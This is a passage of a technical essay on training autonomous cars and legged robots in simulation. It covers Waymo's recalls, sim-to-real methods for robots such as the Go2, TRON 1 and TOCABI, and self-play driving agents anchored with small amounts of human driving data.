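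The recall covers systems produced since March 2022. If the defect was there from the start, real driving took about four years to expose it. This supports Waymo's view to some extent, since no other method had led to a correction before then. The delay also shows that real driving can be a slow way to find defects. Engineers can simulate a flood as often as they like, and Waymo has a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, for rare hazards.

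Waymo's first remedy used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. It didn't make the cars better at handling a flooded road, and NHTSA recorded the final remedy as still under development. Such restrictions can prevent a repeat only where the company can predict the flood.

### Closed freeway lanes

Road works are among the most foreseeable hazards in driving, and Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April 2026, when cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

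The Phoenix events were perception failures. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing doesn't break down the seven cars by cause, so it is unclear how many recognised the zone and entered it anyway.

Waymo suspended freeway driving and changed the software so that the car recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows down when it might be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

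Cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Rivers reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes three cars that drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, presumably among the eight. On another Bay Area freeway, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

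California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), and as of 30 November the company had no final remedy.

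The June fix didn't keep the cars out of closed lanes. It is less clear whether it failed in the situations it was meant for. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). These may differ from the circumstances in May. The autumn events caused no collisions or injuries.

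Waymo's essay describes a separate safety system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. That system can enforce a lane closure only if the car has recognised it, which may be why the system didn't prevent these events.

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had foreseen that officers would direct its cars, and its essay gives reading their hand signals as an example use of its vision-language models, which interpret images with the help of language. The interruption seems to have been new. The company finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

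### What the records cannot settle

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to passing school buses, with the results, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The public records cannot prove that simulation failed, because they do not show which scenarios Waymo had simulated before any of these failures or how it had trained the policy.

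Several explanations fit these facts, but only a sim-to-real gap would count directly against simulation as a substitute for the road. Waymo may have simulated a bus whose lights or movements differed from a real bus's in a way that mattered, which would be such a gap. It may instead never have simulated a bus that triggered the faulty prediction, in which case its set of tests was incomplete but the simulator may have been good enough. Or the policy may have failed in simulation without anyone noticing, which would be a fault in the checking.

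It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning was involved in these cases. Waymo mentions it as one technique among several, and the faulty feature in the school-bus case could have come from training or from a programmer. The recalls provide evidence about finding faults in a finished driving system, but little about how much experience it takes to train a policy.

Most of these failures don't show that the miles had to be driverless, either. A safety driver who felt the car pull away beside a stopped bus, or saw it steer between cones, could have braked, and the engineers would have learned much the same thing at less risk. The wrong answer from Michigan is the most likely exception. But the number of miles also matters, and a company that has to pay a driver for every car will collect fewer miles.

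### Rare failures and repeatable tests

The reply from the simulation side is that these failures are rare and that engineers can turn each one into a permanent test. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use for about nine weeks, so its 12 citations work out at

18 million miles ÷ 12 = 1.5 million miles, or 2.4 million kilometres, per citation.

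Eleven closed-lane events on freeways in 40 days would be about one per million miles if the fleet still drove two million miles a week, but it has grown since then, so the rate is probably lower. Waymo also reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. On this view, developers don't need to drive millions more miles to see the same failure again, because a simulator can repeat one recorded event thousands of times with small changes to the bus, the cones or the weather.

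An average per mile doesn't show how often a car fails when it meets the hazard, because most miles contain no stopped school bus and many are nowhere near a freeway. Calculating a failure rate per bus would require the number of encounters, which NHTSA asked for but which isn't public.

The failures also come in clusters. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Every car runs nearly the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. Identical software allows one correction to reach the whole fleet within days, but until then each additional car adds to the number of failures. Claims Journal mentions October 2026 reports that Waymo planned a fleet of 20,000. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars keep meeting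 situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to more cities.

Turning failures into tests is sound engineering, and Waymo already does it, but the results so far are mixed. Waymo validated the school-bus fix before installing it, yet most of the violations NHTSA has identified happened afterwards. Waymo's cars were driving in closed lanes again about three months after the June update. Both fixes may have prevented many more failures than they missed, since nobody has published how often the old software would have failed in the same places.

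A test based on a past failure covers that failure and whatever variations the engineers think to add. After the Bay Area events, they could vary the spacing of the cones and the traffic alongside. They could just as easily simulate a remote assistant giving the wrong answer, but someone first has to think of varying the assistant's answer.

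## Is simulated physics close enough for walking?

Real robots have walked using policies trained in simulation since 2018, so simulated physics is good enough for some walking. But a robot can stay on its feet and still show a sim-to-real gap. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) commanded a real Unitree Go2 with a simulation-trained policy to walk backwards at 0.3 metres per second, and it walked at about 0.15. An error that only slows the robot on a flat floor may make it fall on soft ground or under a heavy load.

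### How small errors change a gait

Simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a real motor smooths out quick changes in the command, so the torque arrives late and its peaks are too low. The leg then pushes off later and more weakly than it did in training, and the next foot comes down at a different moment. Delays in the sensors or the computer have a similar effect, because the policy reacts to a posture the robot is no longer in.

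Errors in simulated ground contact matter most at touchdown, when a leg switches from swinging to carrying weight. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) compares one rear leg in simulation and on hardware. In simulation, the torque in the lower leg jumps at touchdown to support the robot. On the real robot, the foot reached the ground late, so the joint sped up and the controller cut the torque until contact. That controller plans with equations, not a learned policy, but a learned policy has to handle the same late contact.

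Errors in joint sensors give a robot the wrong positions for its feet. If the angle sensor at a hip is off by 2 degrees, a foot 35 centimetres below it is 1.2 centimetres from where the reading places it, which matters at the edge of a stair. Robots' bodies also bend. *Gait Generation Balancing Joint Load and Mobility for Legged Modular Robots* (2026) describes robots with 3D-printed bodies that walked more slowly than in simulation because their bodies sagged and their swinging legs touched the ground too early. The likely causes were bending parts, play in the joints and friction, though nobody measured how much each contributed. Play tends to grow as joints wear, so a simulator that matches a new robot may not match it a year later.

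### The limits of wider randomisation

Widening the ranges in domain randomisation looks like an obvious way to cover more of these errors. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show why this has a limit. In simplified form, a simulator with randomised parameters p solves

M·a + h + c = u + τ(s, p)

Here a stands for the joint accelerations, M for the robot's inertia, h for gravity and the effects of speed, c for ground contact and u for the motor torques. All of these keep their standard values, and τ is the entire effect of changing the parameters in state s. Randomising the physics is therefore equivalent to adding extra torques at the joints.

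Drawing new parameters changes these torques only in ways that the simulator's equations allow. If the equations leave out the springiness of a gearbox, no range of masses and friction values will produce it. Cha and colleagues add that in many simulators, engineers can't vary some of the properties that the equations do include, such as the softness of the ground.

Randomisation also made the Minitaur's policies cautious, and with wide ranges the caution can go too far. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for TRON 1, a 19-kilogram two-legged robot with points for feet. They trained one policy with loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction from 0.05 to 1.5, which covered both test conditions, a 15-kilogram load and a floor with a friction of 0.25. In simulated tests of this policy, the robot sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which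 the team counted as failure. A policy trained on the same ranges with the kind of adaptation module that Kumar and colleagues built completed 70% of its 10-second test segments with the load and 95% on the slippery floor. It was still less accurate and used more power than a policy adapted to the specific condition.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Engineers can instead measure the robot and correct the simulator, which they call system identification. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, fix the robot's body in the air and swing all its joints at once for 20 to 60 seconds, faster and faster. A program then sends the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters p, and looks for the parameters that minimise

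average over time of ‖real joint angles − simulated joint angles(p)‖²

For a robot with 12 joints, p contains 49 numbers. Four describe each joint's inertia, damping, dry friction and sensor offset, and one is a delay shared by the whole robot. The search repeatedly samples new sets of parameters near the best ones so far.

The robot hangs in the air because the body's inertia would otherwise hide the joints' behaviour. During agile movement on the ground, the body's inertia can be 10 to 100 times that of the legs and motors. The method needs only joint angles, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues trained their motor network on torque data, which many robots can't measure.

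Policies trained in the fitted simulators walked without further training on three main robots and ten others. Bjelonic and colleagues randomised ground friction, terrain and pushes, since leg movements in the air can't be used to measure ground conditions, but they did not randomise the robots' own dynamics. Accurate motor models also let them simplify the reward to four terms, one of which penalises the motors' energy losses. ANYmal used 32% less energy to cover a given distance than with earlier methods.

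A fit can go wrong when different parameter values produce the same motion. Multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and controller strength by the same number leaves its movement unchanged, so Bjelonic and colleagues fixed the controller settings at their known values. Dai and colleagues made a more serious error when fitting load and friction to walking data. With the 15-kilogram load, a policy trained on the fitted values completed 96% of its simulated test segments. But on the slippery floor, the fit put the friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the policy failed in every segment.

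### Learning a correction

If a network can learn the simulator's total error, nobody has to identify which parameter is wrong. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) first trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate movements from videos of people. They then ran the policies on the real robot and recorded its motion with cameras and its own sensors. When they replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, the simulated robot's motion drifted away from the recording.

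A second network learns to remove this drift by adjusting the actions:

next state = simulator(state, action + correction)

The simulator starts from a recorded state. The network's reward rises as the result gets closer to the next recorded state and falls as the corrections get larger. If the simulated motors are so strong that the simulated robot can jump when the real one can't, the network learns to weaken the leg actions until the simulated jump fails too. The team then freezes the network, trains the policy further in the corrected simulator, and runs the new policy on the real robot without the correction.

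The G1 learned to jump 1.5 metres forwards and to turn 180 degrees in the air. It followed the original movements more closely than it did with system identification, domain randomisation or a correction that adjusts the simulated state directly. Researchers can therefore use a handful of real failures to build a simulator in which the robot fails the same way as often as training requires. However, the method needs a motion-capture system and a policy that can already attempt the movement on the real robot.

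### Disturbing the joints at random

Cha and colleagues use no real data. If all errors in the physics act like extra torques, training can add such torques directly, without the simulator's restrictions on their form. At the start of each simulated episode, the program creates a small neural network with random weights that are never trained. The network turns the robot's current state into disturbances of up to 50 newton metres at the joints and 80 newtons on the body, and the policy has to walk despite them. Half the simulated robots train without disturbances, because otherwise the policy doesn't learn a proper gait.

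The team tested this on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. In simulation, they gave the joints a springiness that none of the policies had been trained on and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 metres per second. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomisation, two fell and one made no progress. The policies trained with the random networks still walked, averaging 0.36 metres per second. They even did better on the physics that the ordinary policies had trained on, where 99.7% of their simulated robots lasted 20 seconds, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary policies.

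On the real robot, both methods worked about equally well on the laboratory floor, although it was uneven and slippery. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell, while every policy trained with the random networks got across. The mat was only 2 metres long, so a crossing at the commanded 0.4 metres per second took about five seconds.

### Training inside learned dynamics

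For larger changes, Dai and colleagues replaced the physics simulator with a learned world model. They trained the model in simulation, then adjusted it with about 30 minutes of data from the real TRON 1 in each test condition, with the load or on an oiled plastic sheet. The policy then practised entirely inside the model. In five real trials per condition, the original policy, which had trained on a narrow range, failed every time. The adapted policy succeeded in four trials with the load and all five on oil. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 28%, but the adapted policy clearly improved on the original.

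The data had to come from many different policies. A model trained on data from a single good policy predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the physics simulator. With the amount of data fixed at 40,000 transitions, the adapted policy scored 0.15 when one policy collected the data, 0.42 when 50 did, and 0.90 when 320 did. On the real robot, the team used 20 policies, including unfinished ones from earlier in training. The imagined runs also had to be short. Lengthening them from 2 seconds to 20 let the model's errors build up and cut simulated success on the slippery floor from 94% to 13%.

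*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a similar system in more detail. The system, the Robotic World Model, predicts how the four-legged ANYmal D will move, and its developers have used a later version to train policies that ran on the real robot. Singh rebuilt the model, trained 101 variants, and tested policies from some of them in a separate, hand-built physics simulator. For the main questions, Singh set the decision rules before taking the measurements, so the results couldn't influence the rules.

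The developers claim that feeding the model its own successive predictions during training works better than giving it the true state at every step. This is one of their main claims, and it held up. On all ten recorded walks, each left out of training in turn, their method gave smaller errors after 7.4 seconds. A model trained on true states is slightly better at predicting the very next step but never learns to deal with its own mistakes, so testing only that step would have favoured the wrong method.

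But accurate predictions did not guarantee a policy that could walk. In a pilot test, a policy trained in the released model fell in 10% of episodes. Singh then trained policies in three models built from the released recording. These models predicted walking well, but the policies fell in every episode, even though they had earned higher rewards in their own models than the first policy had in the released one. The recording contains 200 seconds of steady trotting and no falls, and the models almost never predicted a fall. Training had found movements that wrongly earned rewards in the models, and the models did not end episodes when the robot should have fallen.

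Singh trained new models on more data, 6 million transitions from the hand-built simulator, including noisy and random movements, but none produced a policy that walked. Singh attributes this partly to mistakes in the models' design and too little training.

In the last experiment, Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained each a little further on data from the hand-built simulator. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 then failed to produce walking policies. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to make a copy fail. The main preregistered tests were inconclusive, so it is still unclear which check would have predicted these failures. A secondary test, which ran a known walking policy inside each model, ranked the models well, but it may measure only how far a copy has moved from the original model.

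The audit covered only one robot and one gait, included no hardware tests, and trained its policies only briefly. But its central finding matches what Dai and colleagues saw: a model trained on too narrow a range of movement predicts success where the robot would fall. A learned model is therefore a poor way to avoid failures altogether, because it needs examples of failure from either the real robot or an ordinary simulator.

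### Continuing to learn on the robot

The remaining fix is to keep training the policy on the real robot. As and colleagues studied this in more than 100 training runs on three real machines. A Franka Panda robot arm had to lift a cube using a small camera image, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a given spot. All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on the hardware. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car slid past its goal. Policies trained with PPO instead of SAC lost performance in the same way, so SAC was not the cause.

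Simply continuing to train with SAC can destroy the skill. The critic learned its values from simulated physics, so on the real machine some of them are too high. The policy shifts towards the overrated actions, which take the machine into states that the critic knows even less about, and its estimates there are worse still. As and colleagues call this a downward spiral. Their analysis gives a limit on how far one policy update can go astray:

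error in the policy update ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e

Here e is the critic's error, q the fraction of it that remains after one critic update, M the number of critic updates before each policy update, β the policy's learning rate, and C the policy's sensitivity to the critic. If each critic update removes a tenth of the remaining error (q = 0.9), 20 updates leave about 12% of the original error.

The most important measure was therefore to update the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and with a lower learning rate. Without this, none of the three machines improved, even with other precautions. The algorithm also reused old data, drawing half of each sample from earlier data and half from new experience, then gradually shifting to new data alone. Keeping the simulated data made learning steadier, and keeping data from earlier real runs made it faster.

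When the old data is no longer available, the machine can first run the simulation-trained policy for a while without changing it. This took 5,000 transitions on the Go1 and 1,250 on the car, and both lost performance without it. The arm managed without this step and grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets.

In the Go1 experiment, As and colleagues deliberately restricted the speeds the robot practised in simulation, so that there would be something left to learn. A policy trained without that restriction, on 8,192 randomised simulated robots, transferred well to the real robot with no further training. A policy trained on only 128 did equally well in simulation but was less stable on the real robot.

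Tsuruhara and colleagues protect the old skill by leaving it untouched. They put human shoes on a Go2, which changed the weight, shape and grip of its feet. They froze the original network of about 190,000 weights and added two small modules with about 5,600 weights in total, which at first have no effect. Only the modules learn on the robot, from

30,000 steps ÷ 50 steps per second = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes of data.

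In simulation, shoes cut the robot's speed to 67% of its barefoot speed on average, and the modules raised it to 93.5%. On the real robot, the team measured only backward walking, the worst direction in simulation. When commanded to walk at 0.3 metres per second, the robot in shoes sped up from 0.10 to 0.25 metres per second with the modules, faster than it had walked barefoot. Nobody had to step in during training, and nothing broke. But the system can't stand the robot up after a fall, so it doesn't yet suit changes that cause frequent falls.

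Freezing the network may not be essential. On four other kinds of simulated footwear, the robot reached 107% of its barefoot speed with the modules and 98% when PPO retrained the whole policy. The spiral that As and colleagues describe arises when a policy follows an outdated critic too closely, and PPO may help prevent this by limiting each policy change.

### When no real practice is needed

The best policies now cross difficult ground without any training on the real robot. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that uses no camera. The real robot got over a 30-centimetre obstacle in 17 of 20 attempts, climbed all 85 steps of a slippery tiled staircase, and reached 4 metres per second on a flat floor. It also walked on sand, snow and ice. Policies trained in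 the same simulator with three other published methods never got over the obstacle and climbed only 12 to 24 of the steps.

Such differences can be invisible during training, where rival policies reached similar or higher terrain levels. Wu and colleagues therefore chose their policy by testing candidates in a second physics simulator. That simulator's predictions of how accurately the real robot would follow commands were about a third closer than the training simulator's. A policy that has learned to exploit one simulator's errors is likely to do worse in another, so testing in a second simulator is an easy check to run before risking a robot.

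| Task | Real data used in training | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, 30-centimetre obstacle (Wu and colleagues) | None | 17 of 20 attempts |
| TOCABI, soft mat (Cha and colleagues) | None | All policies crossed |
| Walking on 13 types of robot (Bjelonic and colleagues) | 20 to 60 seconds per recording, legs in the air | Walked without further training |
| Go2 in shoes, walking backwards (Tsuruhara and colleagues) | 10 minutes | From 33% to 83% of the commanded speed |
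| TRON 1 with 15 kilograms (Dai and colleagues) | 30 minutes | From 0 to 4 of 5 trials |
| TRON 1 on oil (Dai and colleagues) | 30 minutes | From 0 to 5 of 5 trials |

For four-legged robots, simulated physics is close enough for ordinary walking, stairs and rough ground if the motor model is good and the training is varied. Humanoids can also walk on firm floors without real-world practice, but there is little evidence that they can do so on soft ground. Real data still helps with jumps and other fast whole-body movements, and with changes to the robot or the ground that training didn't cover. The amount of data ranges from under a minute for measuring the joints to about half an hour for adapting to an extreme load.

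That half hour may still involve many falls. TRON 1's original policy failed every trial in the conditions where the team collected its data, and Dai and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell during collection. They name safer data collection as their next task.

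## Do simulated road users behave like people?

In ordinary driving, a conventional controller can compensate for very simple simulated physics, as it did for Steinecker and colleagues, but it cannot make other drivers behave as they did in the simulator. If simulated drivers differ from people, a policy can train on 9,500 years of simulated driving, as Gigaflow's did, and still respond wrongly to real drivers.

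### Why driving differs from chess

Chess programs have become superhuman through self-play, without learning from human games. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the best strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so a program that finds this strategy doesn't need to know how people play. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) note in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that driving is different. Two drivers both lose if they crash and both gain if they agree on who goes first, so each has to know what the other expects.

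Suppose a parked lorry leaves room for only one car at a time. The blocked car has the lorry in its lane, and the other car is coming towards it in a clear lane. A car earns 1 for getting through first and 0.9 for getting through second. If both wait until time runs out, they earn nothing, and if both go, they crash and each loses 1. The table lists the blocked car's reward first.

| | Clear car goes | Clear car waits |
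|---|---|---|
| Blocked car goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0.9 |
| Blocked car waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither car would do better by changing only its own. Leaving aside random choices, this situation has two: the blocked car waits while the other goes, or the reverse. Copies of one policy can learn either. If each copy is the blocked car half the time, its average reward is the same 0.95 under both conventions, so the reward favors neither.

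Human drivers usually expect the blocked car to wait. A policy that learned the opposite convention will crash into them when it is the blocked car and get stuck when it isn't, for an average reward of −0.5. More self-play wouldn't correct this, because the policy still earns 0.95 when it drives with copies of itself.

The example exaggerates the problem, since real drivers can watch each other and change their minds. Training can also prepare a policy for unfamiliar habits, as Gigaflow did by giving every driver random rewards. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, consider that approach highly effective but resource-intensive. They tested self-play policies trained without such variety on 1,000 crowded scenes from Waymo's public recordings, with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. The policies had close to zero at-fault collisions among cars driven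 by the same kind of policy, but about ten times as many among cars that follow a simple distance-keeping formula. The gap remained after 100 billion training steps, and a more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened it.

Simulated cars also get into standoffs. In CARLA, Sisask and colleagues saw their car pull out to pass another vehicle and meet an oncoming car. Both cars braked, and neither resolved the situation. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that well-trained self-play policies usually fail by running out of time, either because the car repeatedly gives way or because it is stuck in a standoff. To fix this, they rewind the simulation to a point before the failure and let the stuck car try again in a more cautious or more aggressive style. The policy learns from a retry only if the car succeeds again in a second run and causes no new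 or earlier crash among the other cars. The extra training used 1% as many transitions as the original training and raised scores in all eight kinds of traffic.

### Why copying people is not enough

Imitation learning seems able to teach simulated road users human conventions, because the recordings it learns from contain them. But in cars, as in walking robots, a small error leads to a situation outside the recordings, where the next action is likely to be worse.

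In the worst case, such errors grow with the square of the driving time. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps and never recovers from one. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is about 0.001 × t, so over T steps it spends about

0.001 × T² ÷ 2

steps in unfamiliar situations. For a nine-second scene at ten steps per second, that is about 4 steps, compared with 0.09 if the policy recovered from each mistake at once. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the number.

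Imitation also doesn't measure danger directly. Drifting 20 centimetres to the right counts as the same error whether the lane beside the car is empty or has a cyclist in it. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues report that the two best imitation models in Waymo's 2024 simulation challenge had collisions in 5 to 6% of scenes, though the recorded drivers hardly ever crashed. Their own self-play policy collided in 0.44% of 10,000 new scenes, but it was driving among copies of itself.

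Waymo's researchers had combined the two methods by 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles (160,000 kilometres) of human driving in San Francisco. It maximised

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the recorded actions

where λ sets the weight of the imitation term. The reward only discouraged getting within about a metre of other vehicles or the road edge, and imitation supplied the rest of the driving style. On the hardest scenes, this policy had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. A policy trained on the reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly.

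### Thirty minutes of human driving

That method still needed a large collection of recordings. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how small a collection would be enough for their method, which they call spiced self-play.

The first step is to train a network by imitation on a small sample of Waymo's recordings, using only the car that carried the sensors, which an expert drove manually. This network, called the anchor, then stays fixed. It drives poorly by itself. An anchor trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of test scenes without a failure.

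A new policy then learns by self-play with PPO. It earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, τ is the anchor, π_θ is the policy and o is an observation. The average E runs over the situations that the policy itself gets into, and λ is 0.075. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's:

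D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a|o) × ln(τ(a|o) ÷ π(a|o)), summed over all actions a

If the anchor waits at the lorry 90% of the time, the divergence is zero when the policy does the same, 0.37 when it waits half the time and 1.76 when it waits 10% of the time. Since both conventions at the lorry earn the same reward, even a small penalty on divergence can make the policy favour the human one. The reward can still outweigh the penalty where following the anchor would cause a crash.

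Each policy trained for 20 billion transitions:

20,000,000,000 × 0.1 seconds ≈ 63 years

This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and involved less than a hundredth of Gigaflow's driving time. The team then tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of the policy driving every car, and then with the policy driving one car while everyone else followed their recorded paths. The comparison model, SMART, learns by imitation to predict how all the road users in a scene will move.

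| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions, recorded traffic | All collisions, among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| SMART | 30 hours | 3.3% | 7.7% |
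| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Spiced self-play trained on 30 minutes of human driving had fewer than half as many at-fault collisions as an imitation model trained on 2,500 times as much data. Using more than 30 minutes made no clear difference to the at-fault collision rate, as the differences were within the margin of error.

The spiced policy's crashes were also milder. The change in speed exceeded 15 mph (24 km/h), above which the risk of serious injury is much higher, in 2% of its collisions, compared with 23% of the plain policy's. The plain policy reached its destination sooner, in 3.8 seconds on average compared with 6.4 for the spiced policy. Discounting encourages early arrival, because with γ at 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. Nothing in the plain reward favours a normal pace.

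However, the spiced policies left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of data compared with 0.6% for plain self-play. Human data made the policy safer for other road users but hardly changed the share of scenes completed without any failure, which was 96.8% compared with 96.7%.

### Traffic that cannot react

The recorded cars in the main test could not react to the policy's car. If the policy pulls out in front of a recorded car, that car doesn't brake, and if the policy waits longer than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it. The at-fault rule excludes many of these collisions by counting only those in which the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The test still favours policies that stay close to the recorded driver's path and timing, because the recorded traffic left room for that driver. Part of the benefit of human data may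 come from this bias.

Another of the team's experiments supports this suspicion. Policies trained directly against recorded traffic had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes in the same kind of test, a lower rate than any spiced policy. But when copies of these policies drove among each other, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2%. They had learned to drive around cars that never respond to them, so their training is of limited use among people, who do respond.

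Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also ran the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. When the other cars replayed their recorded paths, using 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. When the other cars reacted using the distance-keeping formula, the reduction was smaller, from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the policy with three hours of data had a rate of 3.6%. The advantage of human data is therefore less certain when the traffic responds. The formula-driven cars can brake for a vehicle ahead, but they stay in the middle of their lanes and can't negotiate as people do.

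### Maps and starting positions are data too

The 30 minutes count only the driving that the anchor copied. Self-play also used up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the road layout and each road user's starting position and destination. At nine seconds each, those scenes come from

50,000 × 9 seconds = 125 hours of recordings.

Practising in more scenes greatly reduced collisions. The policy with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 14% of the test scenes after practising in 10 scenes, but in only 0.7% after practising in 50,000. Plain self-play improved similarly. Its collision rate in recorded traffic, counting all collisions and not just those it caused, fell from 25% to 2%. A policy that has seen only a few junctions apparently doesn't learn how to drive through others.

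Road layouts and starting positions are easier to collect than recordings of good human driving. A developer can often get the layouts from existing maps, and a starting position requires only a moment of observation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapts a driving policy to a new city by having it practise on the city's maps, without recordings of local drivers.

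Thirty minutes of data may also be too little to capture unusual conventions. The anchor's 200 scenes have only about an 18% chance of including a situation that occurs once in 1,000 scenes. The training and test recordings came from the same Waymo collection, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would fit in with traffic in places where people drive differently.

### A larger anchor, or none

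*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used much more human driving data to anchor self-play, through an imitation model trained on Waymo's full public collection. The model takes the whole scene as input, while each car's policy receives only the car's surroundings. The policy earns extra reward for actions to which the model assigns high probability, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the model.

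The penalty runs in the opposite direction to the one in spiced self-play:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|o) × ln(π(a|o) ÷ π_ref(a|s))

Here π_ref is the anchor and s is the full scene. The penalty weights each action by how often the policy takes it, so it is large when the policy does things people rarely do. In spiced self-play, the penalty is instead large when the policy neglects things people often do. In SPACeR, the penalty mattered much more than the extra reward, which didn't improve realism by itself.

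The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures realism by running each scene 32 times and scoring how well the resulting speeds, distances and positions fit what the recorded road users did. SPACeR scored 0.741, plain self-play 0.710 and the best imitation model 0.766. The anchor didn't have to score very well itself. One with a tenth of the weights scored only 0.64, but the policy trained with it scored 0.73.

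*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came a year later from an overlapping team at the same company, Applied Intuition. It trained simulated cars, pedestrians and cyclists together by self-play, without recordings of anyone's movements. Each type has its own physics and rewards. Pedestrians lose reward for being on the road away from a crossing, cyclists gain reward for keeping to the edge of the road, and a car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

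| Policy | Recordings of human movement | Overall realism | Interaction | Use of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, fine-tuned | Learns from them directly | 0.752 | 0.715 | 0.815 |
| SPACeR | Learns from them through its anchor | 0.717 | 0.754 | 0.863 |
| SHRED | None | 0.721 | 0.778 | 0.832 |

These scores come from the SHRED team's tests on the 2024 version of the challenge. On that version, Distelzweig and colleagues found that recorded road users score about 0.80 and random movement scores 0.41. SPACeR's score of 0.741 isn't directly comparable, because pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths in its tests. SHRED's score fell to 0.686 when all types of road user had the same physics and rewards. Practising with pedestrians and cyclists that learn also helped the cars. On 80 difficult planning scenes, SHRED scored 67.5, while a version that had practised with scripted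 pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2.

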